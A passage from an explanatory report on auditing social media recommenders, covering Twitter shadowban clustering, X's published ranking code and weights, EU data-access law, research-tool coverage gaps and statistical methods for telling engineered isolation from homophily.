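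Restrictions also overlapped in a regular way. Almost every account whose tweets were unavailable was also missing from search and from the typing suggestions. Of the accounts missing from the typing suggestions, only 53% were missing from search and 9% had unavailable tweets. Le Merrer and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of graduated penalties, with harsher restrictions for repeat offenders. That would suggest a policy, but the software might also apply the milder restrictions automatically whenever it applies a severe one, and a single snapshot cannot show which restriction came first.

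### Testing the "bug" explanation

To test Twitter's explanation, the researchers turned it into a precise claim, that a bug affects every account with the same probability μ, independently of the others. The probability that an ego network of n accounts contains exactly k restricted ones is then

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × μᵏ × (1 − μ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial formula, which also gives the chance of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Le Merrer and colleagues set μ to 2.34%, the overall rate around random accounts, and asked how likely each ego network would be.

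The most extreme network had 703 accounts. A random bug should have restricted about 16 of them, give or take four, but about 319 (45.4%) had restrictions. The researchers put the probability of a random bug producing this result at 1.26 × 10⁻³¹⁵. The probability is still negligible when multiplied by a thousand to account for their having picked the most extreme of roughly a thousand networks. Four other networks had restriction rates between 23% and 44%.

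Some large networks, by contrast, had suspiciously few restricted accounts. If a bug affected 2.34% of accounts at random, the chance that it would miss every account in a network of 900 would be about one in two billion. Restrictions were evidently concentrated in some parts of Twitter and rare in others.

The pattern also appeared between accounts that had interacted with each other. Of the accounts that had interacted with a restricted one, 9.3% were restricted themselves, about four times the overall rate.

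### A model of contagion

Le Merrer and colleagues then tried a model borrowed from the study of epidemics. Each account first becomes restricted with probability p₀, independently of the others. Each restricted account then passes the restriction to each of its neighbours with probability β, and the process stops after that one step. The earlier random bug model is the special case where β is 0.

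Many combinations of p₀ and β produce the right overall rate. The researchers chose the one that came closest to the 9.3% rate among neighbours, with p₀ at about 1.5% and β at 9.55%. With these values, a little under two-thirds of restricted accounts become restricted on their own and the rest through a neighbour.

They simulated this model 10,000 times on each ego network and compared the results with the observations. Observations that were likely under the model being tested were 2.68 times as common for the contagion model as for the random bug model. Very unlikely observations were 5.35 times as common for the random bug model. The improvement in fit is too large to come mainly from having an extra parameter, which nearly always improves fit somewhat.

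The model describes where restrictions were in April 2020. No one observed them spreading, so the word "contagion" should not be taken literally. Le Merrer and colleagues call for repeated measurements that would show whether neighbours lose visibility one after another or all at once.

### Other causes of clusters

The test rejects the hypothesis that a bug restricts accounts at random, but real bugs may not be random. A faulty filter might misread one language or hashtag and restrict the people who use it. Those people are likely to reply to one another, so the restricted accounts would form a cluster. Software that rates an account partly by who interacts with it would also produce clusters, whether its designers had made an error or were trying to catch spammers.

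Ordinary moderation can also produce clusters. Spam accounts often retweet each other, so a filter that works properly will catch many that are close together in the network. People who interact also tend to behave alike, so a neutral rule against some behaviour will affect them together. Homophily creates the same difficulty for friendships.

An invented example shows how little is needed to match the main figures. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to communities where people often post in ways that trigger a spam filter, and the filter restricts 14.5% of them. It restricts 1% of everyone else, and people interact only within their own type of community. Overall, the filter restricts

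0.10 × 14.5% + 0.90 × 1% = 2.35%

of accounts. Among the neighbours of restricted accounts, the rate is

(0.10 × 0.145² + 0.90 × 0.01²) / 0.0235 = 9.3%

Both results almost exactly match the Twitter data, even though no restriction spreads between accounts and nobody is trying to isolate a community. The same kind of explanation would work for a network where 45% of accounts have restrictions, but the community would have to be more extreme, such as a ring of automated accounts.

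Some evidence suggests that behaviour mattered. Le Merrer and colleagues trained a program to predict restrictions from 18 features of an account's public profile. It was right 80.6% of the time on a test set in which about half the accounts were restricted. Four features accounted for nearly half of its decisions: the number of images and videos posted, accounts followed, tweets written and tweets liked. A spam filter could plausibly use such signals, but the prediction does not show that Twitter used them.

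Auditors should not use a program like this to identify restricted accounts in place of a direct check. Restricted accounts were rare on Twitter as a whole, so if the program made errors equally often for restricted and unrestricted accounts, only about 9% of those it labelled as restricted would be restricted.

Finding no clusters would not rule out covert restrictions, because restrictions can look neutral overall, as in Chen and Zaman's simulations. The program also checked whether accounts appeared in search at all. If Twitter had hidden Ben only from people in Ana's group, an auditor searching from an account outside the group would have found him.

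Auditors could learn more by comparing accounts that behave alike. If two communities post equally often, use similar links and attract similar numbers of complaints, a neutral rule based on those behaviours should restrict them at about the same rate. A large gap would suggest that the auditor had missed a relevant behaviour or that the platform treated the communities differently. Repeating the search from accounts in each community would show whether the restrictions applied to everyone or only to one audience. Because X has restricted data collection, such a study might have to rely on users donating the visibility labels that X began testing in 2026.

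## Published code, internal records and access required by law

When two communities behave alike and a platform restricts one of them more, outsiders can rarely find out whether anyone intended it, but someone inside the company might be able to. Suppose engineers had added a rule that removed Ben's community from Ana's suggestions. The company's code repository would contain the rule, the date and the name of whoever added it. Results from the trial before launch would show which outcomes the company was measuring, and a message or approval form might name the manager who agreed and give the reason.

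An auditor with access to internal records would look for the objective that engineers set for the recommender, labels that sort users into groups, exceptions for named accounts, and the people who approved them. Test accounts and data donated by users can provide only indirect evidence of these. Internal records still need interpreting, because a company may label groups to check that it treats them equally.

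### Twitter's 2023 release

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. X's summary of that code lists the main steps of the "For You" feed, including the filters that hide or demote posts. It also lists a service that recommends accounts to follow and supplies posts from those accounts, so the release covered contact suggestions to some extent. But the summary lists only the feed and recommended notifications as products included in the release, not the "Who to Follow" panel.

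The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concluded that the recommendation code Twitter released describes a standard system for predicting engagement, which is some evidence about Twitter's objective. The release left out the trained models and the data behind them, which Narayanan says Twitter could not publish without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run the system to see why it had recommended a particular post. Twitter published the weights for likes, replies and other actions separately from the code.

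Narayanan adds that data matter much more than code. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. An operator could exploit this by deleting accepted suggestions between two communities from its training records. Its model would then learn that such suggestions fail and stop making them. The code would not change, and someone reading it would find nothing wrong.

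Still, the code did reveal that Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Its subscription page had advertised priority for subscribers' replies but not this boost to their ordinary posts. A score four times as high does not mean four times as many readers, as Narayanan points out, and only Twitter could have measured the actual effect.

The code also contained labels for particular people and groups. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) describes one called "author_is_elon" and others for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans. Twitter used them to count how often it showed posts from these accounts, and fed the counts into the system it used to test new features. An engineer would need such counts either to make a feature treat both parties equally or to make it favour one. To tell which Twitter was doing,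 an auditor would need to know which features it had dropped or changed because of the counts. Twitter soon deleted the labels from the public code, but that deletion does not show whether it stopped counting.

Outsiders can also misread code. Some early readers thought Twitter's code proved that it was demoting posts about Ukraine. Messing found that the passage they relied on belonged to Spaces, Twitter's live audio product, and had no effect on ordinary posts.

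### X's releases in 2026

X published new code for its feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, had promised ten days earlier to repeat this every four weeks, with notes explaining what had changed. An update in May added a program that outsiders could run from start to finish and a small trained model. X also added "who to follow" to the feed's list of sources, but does not explain in its summary how it chooses those accounts.

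According to the same summary, X had removed every hand-written feature and most hand-written rules from the system. A large model now learns from each user's history what to show them. Published code is less informative than it was in 2023 because more of the decision now depends on the trained model. An auditor can run the miniature version, but it may not treat two groups as the full model does.

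The August release filled some of these gaps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the ranking weights it was actually using and the code that filters posts.

| Release | What it added | What was missing | Contact suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Feed and notification code, with weights published separately | Trained models, data, most models for detecting rule violations | A service that recommends accounts to follow |
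| May 2026 | A program outsiders can run, a miniature model | The full model, the values of the weights | "Who to follow" as a source for the feed |
| August 2026 | Working weights, visibility code, a tool showing users their labels | Proof that this code is what runs | Focused on posts |

Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, has tracked the weights since then. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a predicted like was worth 0.708 points in early December and a predicted "not interested" −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. Leaving out all other actions, a post's score is

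score = 0.708 × P(like) − 55.72 × P(not interested)

Suppose Ana has a 10% chance of liking a post whether it comes from her own group or from Ben's. If her chance of marking it "not interested" is 0.02% for a post from her group and 0.1% for one from Ben's, the scores are 0.060 and 0.015. A difference of 0.08 percentage points in one predicted reaction cuts the score of Ben's post by three-quarters. The weights are real, so auditors can see how a formula with no term for groups could produce by-product separation. The probabilities are invented, however, and the real ones come from a model that X has not published in full.

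Dated weights also help auditors test for abrupt changes over time. If X raises a penalty on a known day, an auditor can check whether follows between groups changed around then, which was impossible when companies changed their weights in secret.

Mick also describes a change to how X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers. X shows these posts to strangers as a trial, and now includes only people who read the post's language. The obvious purpose is to avoid showing people posts they can't understand. In a country where ethnic groups use different languages, the rule would also reduce contact between them. The code shows that the rule exists, but not whether anyone at X considered or wanted this effect.

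### Whether the published code is what runs

A company could publish one program and run another. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Musk promised to release all of X's code after a security review and to let outside reviewers confirm that it matched the live system. Hutchinson was sceptical because the 2023 release had been only partial despite similar promises.

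For such a check, reviewers would need to build the published program themselves and compare it with the one on X's servers, then do the same for the trained model and the settings. They would also need to repeat the check, because X has changed its weights several times since August and a single inspection would show only what was running that day.

Settings are a particular problem because engineers often write a feature long before they turn it on. Mick found code that would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, but X had switched it off. The public code lacked the final switch for another new penalty, on posts that fish for replies. Mick guessed that this penalty was active but could not confirm it. An auditor who found a rule separating two communities might also be unable to tell whether it was active.

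### The labels X shows to users

When X began testing its visibility tool in August, it said users should be able to judge "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Social Media Today. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) reports that the tool, on a settings page called "Under the Hood", mostly provides aggregate statistics in JSON, a file format meant for software, and is difficult for ordinary users to follow. X updated the tool's report in September to explain possible restrictions better, according to Hutchinson's *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (2026).

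Machine-readable files are convenient for researchers. If several thousand people from two communities donated their files, an auditor could compare how often X restricts each community instead of guessing from search results, as the 2020 study of Twitter did. Aggregate figures would make it harder to tell which posts triggered a restriction.

The tool shows labels on an account or a post, so it is less suited to finding restrictions aimed at one audience. If X hid Ben's posts only from members of Ana's group, the rule might depend on who was reading, and Ben's account could have no label. A report showing no labels would therefore not rule out engineered isolation.

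### The boosting of Musk's posts

In February 2023, Twitter staff and internal documents provided evidence of an exception for one account and of who had ordered it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that Musk, then Twitter's chief executive, demanded changes after his post about the Super Bowl did worse than one by President Joe Biden. At 2:36 on Monday morning, Musk's cousin James urgently asked engineers for help. That day, according to the report as quoted by Fortune (2023), Twitter started boosting Musk's posts by a factor of 1,000, which put them above everyone else's. Futurism adds that the mechanism was known internally as the "power user multiplier".

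Musk called the story "bogus", blamed a disgruntled employee and mentioned a brief bug. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023) quotes his argument that six months of likes and views, relative to his follower count, showed the story to be false. If he meant an average, it would be a poor test, because three days at five times his normal views would have raised a 180-day average by only about 7%.

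Other evidence fits the report. Messing notes that a company boosting Musk would want counts like those the "author_is_elon" label provided, though the label only measured exposure. In feeds that researchers collected that month, Twitter's algorithm showed Musk's account to nearly twice as many participants as the chronological feed did. But an ordinary ranking algorithm might also favour such a popular account, so neither fact would have been convincing without what the staff said.

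The motive for the boost is less clear. Internal estimates suggested that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as they should have, so some people involved may have believed they were fixing a fault. Other engineers thought his engagement had fallen because so many people had blocked or muted him. According to the same Platformer report, Twitter was still boosting his posts after making adjustments, though by a factor of less than 1,000.

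Twitter was pushing one account towards everybody, so this was not engineered isolation. But if the report is right, an owner could get an exception added to a major ranking system in about a day without telling users.

### Users who found themselves following Trump

In January 2025, some Facebook and Instagram users found they were following President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance and suspected that Meta had forced them to. Meta said these users had followed the official accounts of the president and vice president under Joe Biden, and that those accounts pass to the next administration with their followers. KSAT's *Did your account automatically follow Trump on Facebook or Instagram?* (2025) also gave this as the likely reason.

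PolitiFact (2025) rated the claim of forced follows false, based on both Meta's statements and visible traces of the handover. For example, Facebook had archived the presidential account from Trump's first term as "POTUS45", and the current official page had kept its followers.

Some complaints were harder to explain this way. CTV News quoted a user who had repeatedly unfollowed Trump and Vance but found herself following them again, and reported that others had the same experience even after blocking the accounts. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that follow and unfollow requests might take some time while the accounts changed hands. TechSpot (2025) noted that many people insisted they had never followed any political account. They may have forgotten following one years earlier, or there may have been a fault. A data download from before the inauguration could have settled an individual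 case, but only Meta's logs could show how common such cases were.

The episode also shows how changes in ties over time can mislead researchers. An auditor who knew only who had followed whom would have seen a huge number of new ties to Trump appear almost overnight. Most of them appeared because the person behind the account had changed, not because users had made a new choice or a recommender had suggested him.

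### India's demand for an audit trail

Facebook briefly took down a video that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had posted on 23 July 2026. Meta said that an AI filter for fake or edited media had flagged it by mistake. According to *Algorithms under scanner* (Singh, 2026), the government and a parliamentary committee did not accept this as a full answer and demanded a complete technical audit trail from the first sign of the problem to the video's return. At a meeting on 3 August, committee members also asked who had approved or overseen the decision and whether a person reviewed such decisions for prominent accounts.

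The same questions apply to engineered isolation, although this case concerned a removed video rather than suggested contacts. An equivalent trail for Ana and Ben would show whether Ben was ever on Ana's list of candidates, which step removed him, when that step came into use, and who approved it. Meta told the committee it was willing to review its algorithms and would share details with the Ministry of Home Affairs, which does not commit it to publishing the trail.

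The committee's other evidence was weaker. It heard that established parties had reached about 23 million people, while some newer groups linked to protests and other causes had reached up to 27 million. The chairman, Nishikant Dubey, suggested that the platform's rules might favour new or provocative content. That is possible, but groups involved in a current protest could easily attract more interest without any help. Such oversight is also risky, because a government that can demand a ranking system's records may use them to press the platform to show its opponents less.

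### What EU law requires platforms to provide

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, regulators can require very large platforms to explain how their recommenders work and how they tested them. Researchers can request publicly accessible data, such as public posts, under Article 40(12). Those vetted by a national regulator can also seek non-public data under Article 40(4), which became usable in October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect.

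For an audit of contact suggestions, Article 40(4) is much more promising than access limited to public data, which would not include the list of people suggested to Ana. The Commission's rules list examples of data that researchers may request, including relationship networks, records of what individual users saw and the results of feature tests. These could supply the ignored suggestions and randomised comparisons that outsiders usually lack. Applicants must show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to civic discourse or fundamental rights. A political or religious divide might well qualify, but the law does not list separation between groups as a risk.

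Platforms must also assess such risks every year, reduce them, and pay for an independent audit of their compliance. The assessment must cover the recommender, so it could reveal that a company knew its suggestions were dividing people. But the company decides how to investigate, and it can remove confidential material from the assessment before publishing it.

An audit based on documents can also miss what a system does in practice. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors have to test behaviour instead of relying on paperwork and managers' assurances. They ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days, each pair consisting of a minor and an adult with the same interests. TikTok appeared to obey the ban on profiling minors for formal advertisements, but promotional posts outside the law's definition of an advertisement matched minors' interests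 five to eight times as strongly as formal advertisements matched adults'. A platform that separated two communities could similarly pass a compliance audit if no legal duty clearly covered the separation.

Enforcement has so far produced more findings about data access than about platforms' intent. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million for failing to give researchers sufficient access. The December 2025 decision also covered X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. The Commission has made preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok broke the same access rule, and the paper still described them as preliminary when it was published in June 2026.

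A separate Commission investigation concerns X's recommender more directly. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about the system and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of future changes until the end of that year. In January 2026 it widened the investigation to include X's move to a recommender based on Grok, its AI model. Records of who changed what, and why, could help show whether any divide between users was deliberate or accidental. But the investigation is about whether X assessed and reduced risks, so it could end in a penalty without answering that question.

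### What research interfaces leave out

Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of what users see is available through the official research tools. They ran one test account on Instagram from July to November 2024, around the US election, and one on TikTok in January and February 2025, before the German election. They saved more than 4,000 posts shown to these accounts, then looked for them in Meta's Content Library and TikTok's research interface.

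Researchers using the official tools could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts they looked for. For the posts they found, the TikTok tool provided 17% of the data fields that the website sends to a user's browser, and the Instagram tool provided 42%. Some of the missing fields had names suggesting that they recorded demotion or limits on sharing. Researchers can collect these fields with a test account but not with the official tools. The platforms do not document the fields, so their meaning is partly guesswork.

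Most of the loss on Instagram came from excluding accounts with few followers. Meta has lowered the minimum twice.

| Minimum followers | In force from | Share of posts excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Before November 2024 | 49% |
| 1,000 | November 2024 | 11% |
| 100 | November 2025 | 2% |

The 50% figure is therefore out of date, and coverage of the posts that Instagram recommends to strangers is now probably much better. This is less reassuring for a study of who meets whom, because the data excludes people with fewer than 100 followers. Many ordinary people are below that threshold, and they rarely appear in a feed of recommended posts, so the 2% figure understates how many potential contacts are missing.

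Deleted posts are another source of bias. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts had disappeared. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the others. These rates imply that political posts made up about 10% of what the test account had seen but only 7% of what remained, so anyone measuring political contact from the surviving posts would underestimate it. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever is no longer available, so collecting early does not solve the problem.

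The percentages come from one account per platform, so the exact figures could easily differ for other users. The exclusions, however, follow from the platforms' own rules and would affect any study that relied on these tools.

### The French criminal inquiry into X

Unlike researchers, criminal investigators can seize records that a company would not choose to share. Paris prosecutors opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether X had manipulated its algorithm for foreign interference and fraudulently extracted users' data, following complaints from a member of parliament and an official at a public institution. X denied the allegations, called the inquiry politically motivated and refused to give investigators access to its algorithm.

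By February 2026 the inquiry had grown to cover other suspected offences, including some involving Grok. Investigators searched X's Paris offices that month and summoned Musk for a voluntary interview in April. A search may turn up messages about the purpose of a change to the algorithm, which published code would not include. The search is not evidence of guilt, and because the allegation about the algorithm concerns political influence, not the separation of groups, even a conviction would not necessarily mean that X had kept anyone apart.

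### Leaks and company statements

Leakers choose which documents to pass on, and journalists choose which to publish. A leaked message may be authentic and still mislead, for example if it proposes a rule that managers later rejected. Auditors should check the date, look for signs that the company launched the proposed change, and ask for the rest of the conversation.

Companies also choose what to disclose. In 2018 Twitter denied shadow banning, but its definition of the term left out demotion. In late 2022 Musk gave chosen journalists access to internal documents, which they published as the "Twitter Files". These discussed a "Do Not Amplify" setting, and Messing later found a reference to it in the code Twitter published in 2023. Together, the two sources are good evidence that the setting existed, but they do not show how evenly Twitter applied it.

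Leaked documents often show what a company knew more clearly than what it intended. Solarova and colleagues cite internal research made public by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. It showed that the company knew content about appearance made teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and that its algorithms continued to promote it. A similar document about contact suggestions would be evidence of engineered isolation only if it also recorded that the company aimed to keep people apart.

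The absence of a leak is sometimes informative. If n people know about a secret rule and each has a chance q of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that it stays secret for t years is

P(no leak) = (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If q is 2%, a rule known to ten people has a 36% chance of staying secret for five years, while one known to 100 people has a 0.004% chance. These figures may understate the chance of secrecy because they assume that people decide independently whether to leak, and fear of dismissal or prosecution can silence everyone at once. Even so, the absence of a leak is stronger evidence against a scheme that needs many engineers than against one that needs only a few. Dozens of Twitter employees worked on the problem with Musk's posts, and the story was public by Tuesday.

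## How to tell engineered isolation from homophily

An internal order for engineers to keep two groups apart would nearly prove engineered isolation, but auditors seldom get one. They usually have to combine weaker findings and judge how likely each would be under engineered isolation and under homophily.

All three causes of a divide can be present on the same platform, so "choice alone" here means that the platform shows users to each other without regard to group and adds nothing to the divide. Under the other two explanations, the platform adds to the divide, though choice may also contribute.

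### What each explanation predicts

| Evidence | Choice alone | By-product separation | Engineered isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group share of suggestions | Close to the group's share of available people | Higher, in line with past ties and predicted acceptance | Higher, perhaps by more than past ties and predicted acceptance explain |
| Acceptance when out-group people are shown | Clearly lower than for in-group people | Lower or equal | Lower or equal |
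| Matched accounts that differ only in group | Same suggestions, apart from noise | Usually similar, unless the model has learned from names or locations | Different, unless the rule works through something else, such as shared contacts |
| A dated change | No jump when the software changes | Jump when a new model or goal goes live | Jump when the rule starts, unless it starts slowly or has always been there |
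| Clustering of restrictions | None, though users' own blocks can look similar | Clusters of accounts that behave alike | A gap between communities that behave alike, or restrictions that apply to one audience only |
| Internal records | Trials show no effect on the divide | Goals such as accepted suggestions, possibly with warnings about a divide | A stated aim to separate, a rule that does it and a person who approved it |

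The top two rows show whether exposure contributes to the divide, which ties alone could not show in Worlds 1 and 2. Where acceptance records are missing, the follow-back experiments on Twitter are a rough substitute. Neither row is much evidence of motive, because World 3's recommender skewed its suggestions without anyone intending it.

Comparing two accounts that have the same contacts and behaviour but names typical of different religious groups helps distinguish engineered isolation from homophily. If the platform consistently suggests different people to the two accounts, the software must be responding to the names or to something else that signals the group, though it may have learned to do that without instructions.

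A jump in isolation on a known date suggests that somebody made a decision, and that a regulator could request records of it. Clusters of restricted accounts, like those Le Merrer and colleagues found on Twitter, can result from a spam filter working as intended.

An operator trying to avoid detection would choose a method that looks like by-product separation, such as raising the minimum number of shared contacts. That method leaves no gap between matched accounts. Findings from outside the company can therefore make engineered isolation more or less probable, but can rarely rule it out.

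### How far two findings should move an auditor

Bayes' rule shows how to combine findings. The auditor gives each explanation a starting probability and multiplies it by the likelihood of the finding, meaning the chance of seeing that finding if the explanation were true. Dividing by the total for all the explanations makes the results add up to 100%:

P(explanation | finding) = P(explanation) × P(finding | explanation) / Σ [P(explanation) × P(finding | explanation)]

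The numbers in the following example are invented. An auditor first finds that a platform's suggestions are skewed towards users' own groups. The auditor then runs matched accounts and finds a gap between those that differ only in group.

| | Choice alone | By-product separation | Engineered isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Likelihood of the skew | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
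| Probability after the skew | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Likelihood of the gap | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the gap | 1% | 33% | 66% |

The skew nearly rules out choice alone, but it barely helps distinguish engineered isolation from by-product separation. It doubles the probability of engineered isolation and raises the probability of by-product separation by almost the same factor. By-product separation was nine times as probable as engineered isolation before the auditor saw the skew, and is eight times as probable afterwards. The gap between matched accounts distinguishes the two far better, because it is 16 times as likely under engineered isolation as under by-product separation.

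If the audit found no gap, the likelihoods would be 0.98, 0.95 and 0.2, and the probability of engineered isolation would fall from 10% to about 2%.

The final result depends heavily on the inputs, as these changes show:

| Change to the example | Choice alone | By-product separation | Engineered isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 33% | 66% |
| Engineered isolation starts at 1%, by-product separation at 49% | 2% | 72% | 26% |
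| Engineered isolation starts at 20%, by-product separation at 30% | Under 1% | 8% | 92% |
| Likelihood of the gap under by-product separation is 0.2 | Under 1% | 66% | 33% |
| Likelihood of the gap under engineered isolation is 0.2 | 2% | 65% | 33% |

Two auditors could therefore agree on every observation and still disagree about whether engineered isolation is the most likely explanation. They would probably disagree mostly about the 0.05, the chance that a recommender with no hidden purpose treats matched accounts differently. That figure is hard to defend for new accounts, because the recommender has little information about them except a name and a location. Using it also assumes that the skew and the gap are independent evidence. If the recommender relies on names, both findings have the same cause, and an auditor who has already seen the skew should be less surprised by the gap.

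Strong internal evidence would make most of these disagreements unimportant. Suppose an authentic order to separate the groups is 100 times as likely to turn up under engineered isolation as under by-product separation. Finding one would raise the odds in favor of engineered isolation from 2:1 to 200:1. Even for the auditor who started at 1%, the odds would rise to about 37:1.

### Controls that hide earlier steering

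Suppose most of Ana's friends of friends belong to her own group. An auditor who simply counts suggestions may then blame the platform for the effects of schools and neighbourhoods. The usual correction is to compare candidates who have the same number of contacts in common with Ana. This removes the effects of schools and neighbourhoods, but it can also hide the platform's own influence, because its earlier suggestions helped to produce those shared contacts.

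Suppose a platform suppressed suggestions between two groups for several years and then stopped. It now follows a neutral rule, suggesting 20% of candidates with at least five shared contacts and 5% of the rest. An auditor examines 1,000 candidates from each group.

| | In-group candidates | Out-group candidates | Out-group candidates without the earlier suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least five shared contacts | 600 | 200 | 400 |
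| Fewer than five | 400 | 800 | 600 |
| Number suggested | 140 | 80 | 110 |

The raw gap is 60 suggestions. If the auditor compares only candidates with similar numbers of shared contacts, the gap disappears, because the rule treats both groups alike. The platform's earlier suppression accounts for 30 of the 60 missing suggestions and life outside the platform accounts for the other 30, so neither comparison correctly measures what the platform has done.

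*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes both errors. A study has omitted-variable bias when it fails to adjust for a factor it should have adjusted for, and included-variable bias when it adjusts for one it should have left alone. Research on policing has the same difficulty. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) notes that many studies look only at people the police arrested, although discrimination may have affected who was arrested.

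The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against adjusting for anything the suspected cause may have changed, unless the researcher wants only the direct effect. On a platform, the direct effect is what the current software does with the network as it stands. In the example, this effect is zero.

Dropping the control for shared contacts does not solve the problem either. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) shows that including a control is justified only if the treatment did not affect it, and dropping it is justified only if it would not have influenced the outcome anyway. Shared contacts fail both conditions because past suggestions changed them and they would affect future suggestions on any platform that recommends friends of friends.

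A better control is something the platform could not yet have influenced, such as a user's school or the contacts they had when they joined. If auditors suspect a rule that began in 2023, they can match candidates on shared contacts from 2022. Auditors can also use test accounts. When each account grows from a single contact, as in Duskin and colleagues' audit of Twitter, its final network includes the accumulated effect of the platform's suggestions. Cloned accounts with identical histories show only what the software does after the cloning.

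Jung and colleagues propose a different solution, which they tried on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City. They use all the available data to estimate how useful each decision would be, compare groups after adjusting for that estimate alone, and then test how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. For contact suggestions, the estimate might be the chance that a pair would accept each other. However, if the platform had steered its users, its acceptance records would reflect that steering.

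Publishing the gap both with and without the adjustment for shared contacts is safest. If the raw gap is large and the adjusted gap is small, the platform now treats similar candidates alike, but it may still have created the differences in shared contacts.

### Testing many groups until one looks isolated

An auditor who suspects hidden isolation but does not know whom it targets may test every religion, language and region on the platform. With a 5% significance level, the chance that at least one of K groups will look isolated when none is, assuming independent tests, is

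P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95ᴷ

If an auditor runs independent tests on 26 groups at the 5% significance level, and the platform isolates none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 74%. A simulated audit in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has that many groups. If the auditor publishes only the one striking result, readers cannot tell that it was picked from many tests.

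The number of tests grows very quickly when an auditor combines traits. With ten yes-or-no traits, each of which can be required, excluded or ignored, an auditor can define 3¹⁰, or 59,049, groups. At the 5% level, about 2,950 of them would look isolated by chance. According to *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024), even finding the worst-treated combination is a hard computational problem. Different measures and dates count as further tests, so 26 groups, four measures and three possible starting dates give 312 chances of a false alarm.

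The best remedy is for the auditor to write down the groups, the measure, the comparison and the threshold before collecting data, and to deposit this plan somewhere that records the date. The plan should probably stay private until the audit ends, since a company that knew about the test could change its behavior while the test was running.

Some audits have to test many groups because nobody knows where to look, and these can use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of 26 groups would need a p-value below about 0.002. The audit in the earlier example, which compared in-group shares of 75% and 70%, would then need about 2,500 independent suggestions from each group instead of 1,250.

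*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / K) × α

and then flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. Here α is the share of false alarms the auditor will tolerate. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) shows that, in large samples, the procedure also works for overlapping groups if the outcome has only two values. That suits an audit in which every suggestion is either in-group or out-group and users belong to a religion, a language community and a town at once.

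Retesting only the flagged groups with new accounts also removes most false alarms. If none of 26 groups is isolated, testing each one at the 5% significance level produces 1.3 false alarms on average, and retesting the flagged groups at the same level reduces that to 0.065.

### Intended treatment and unequal effect

US discrimination law has a distinction similar to the one between engineered isolation and by-product separation. *Disparate treatment* means taking a trait such as race or gender into account when the law forbids it. *Disparate impact* means that a practice affects groups differently even though it uses only factors that seem harmless. According to *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021), traditional audit studies, such as those that send employers matched applications, test for disparate treatment, while the vast majority of algorithm audits measure disparate impact.

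The legal categories don't match the explanations exactly. A recommender could use religion as an input because it predicts acceptance, which would be different treatment even if nobody wanted to separate people. An operator could also choose a neutral-looking rule because it separates two communities. A test with matched accounts would detect the use of religion in the first case but could miss the deliberate separation in the second.

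### Facebook's delivery of job and housing ads

Advertising is the best-documented case of a platform separating audiences without being asked. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on Facebook ads to learn who would see them. An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, but Facebook decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. This resembles a people recommender that ranks candidates by predicted acceptance.

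The researchers advertised 11 kinds of job to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so they built the audience from North Carolina voter records, taking white voters from some areas and Black voters from others. They could then estimate race from the area where each ad appeared. In the most extreme cases, viewers of ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, viewers of ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and viewers of ads for taxi jobs were 75% Black. Viewers of housing ads varied too, from 51% to 72% Black. When the researchers compared every pair of jobs, with 55 tests each for gender and race, most differences remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

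Ali and colleagues also tested whether viewers' reactions caused the skew. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the software could still read the image. When all US adults were eligible, the invisible "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 60% men and the invisible "female" pictures one that was about 45% men. Viewers couldn't see any difference between the pictures, so their reactions could not have caused this gap. Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and using the result to choose the audience.

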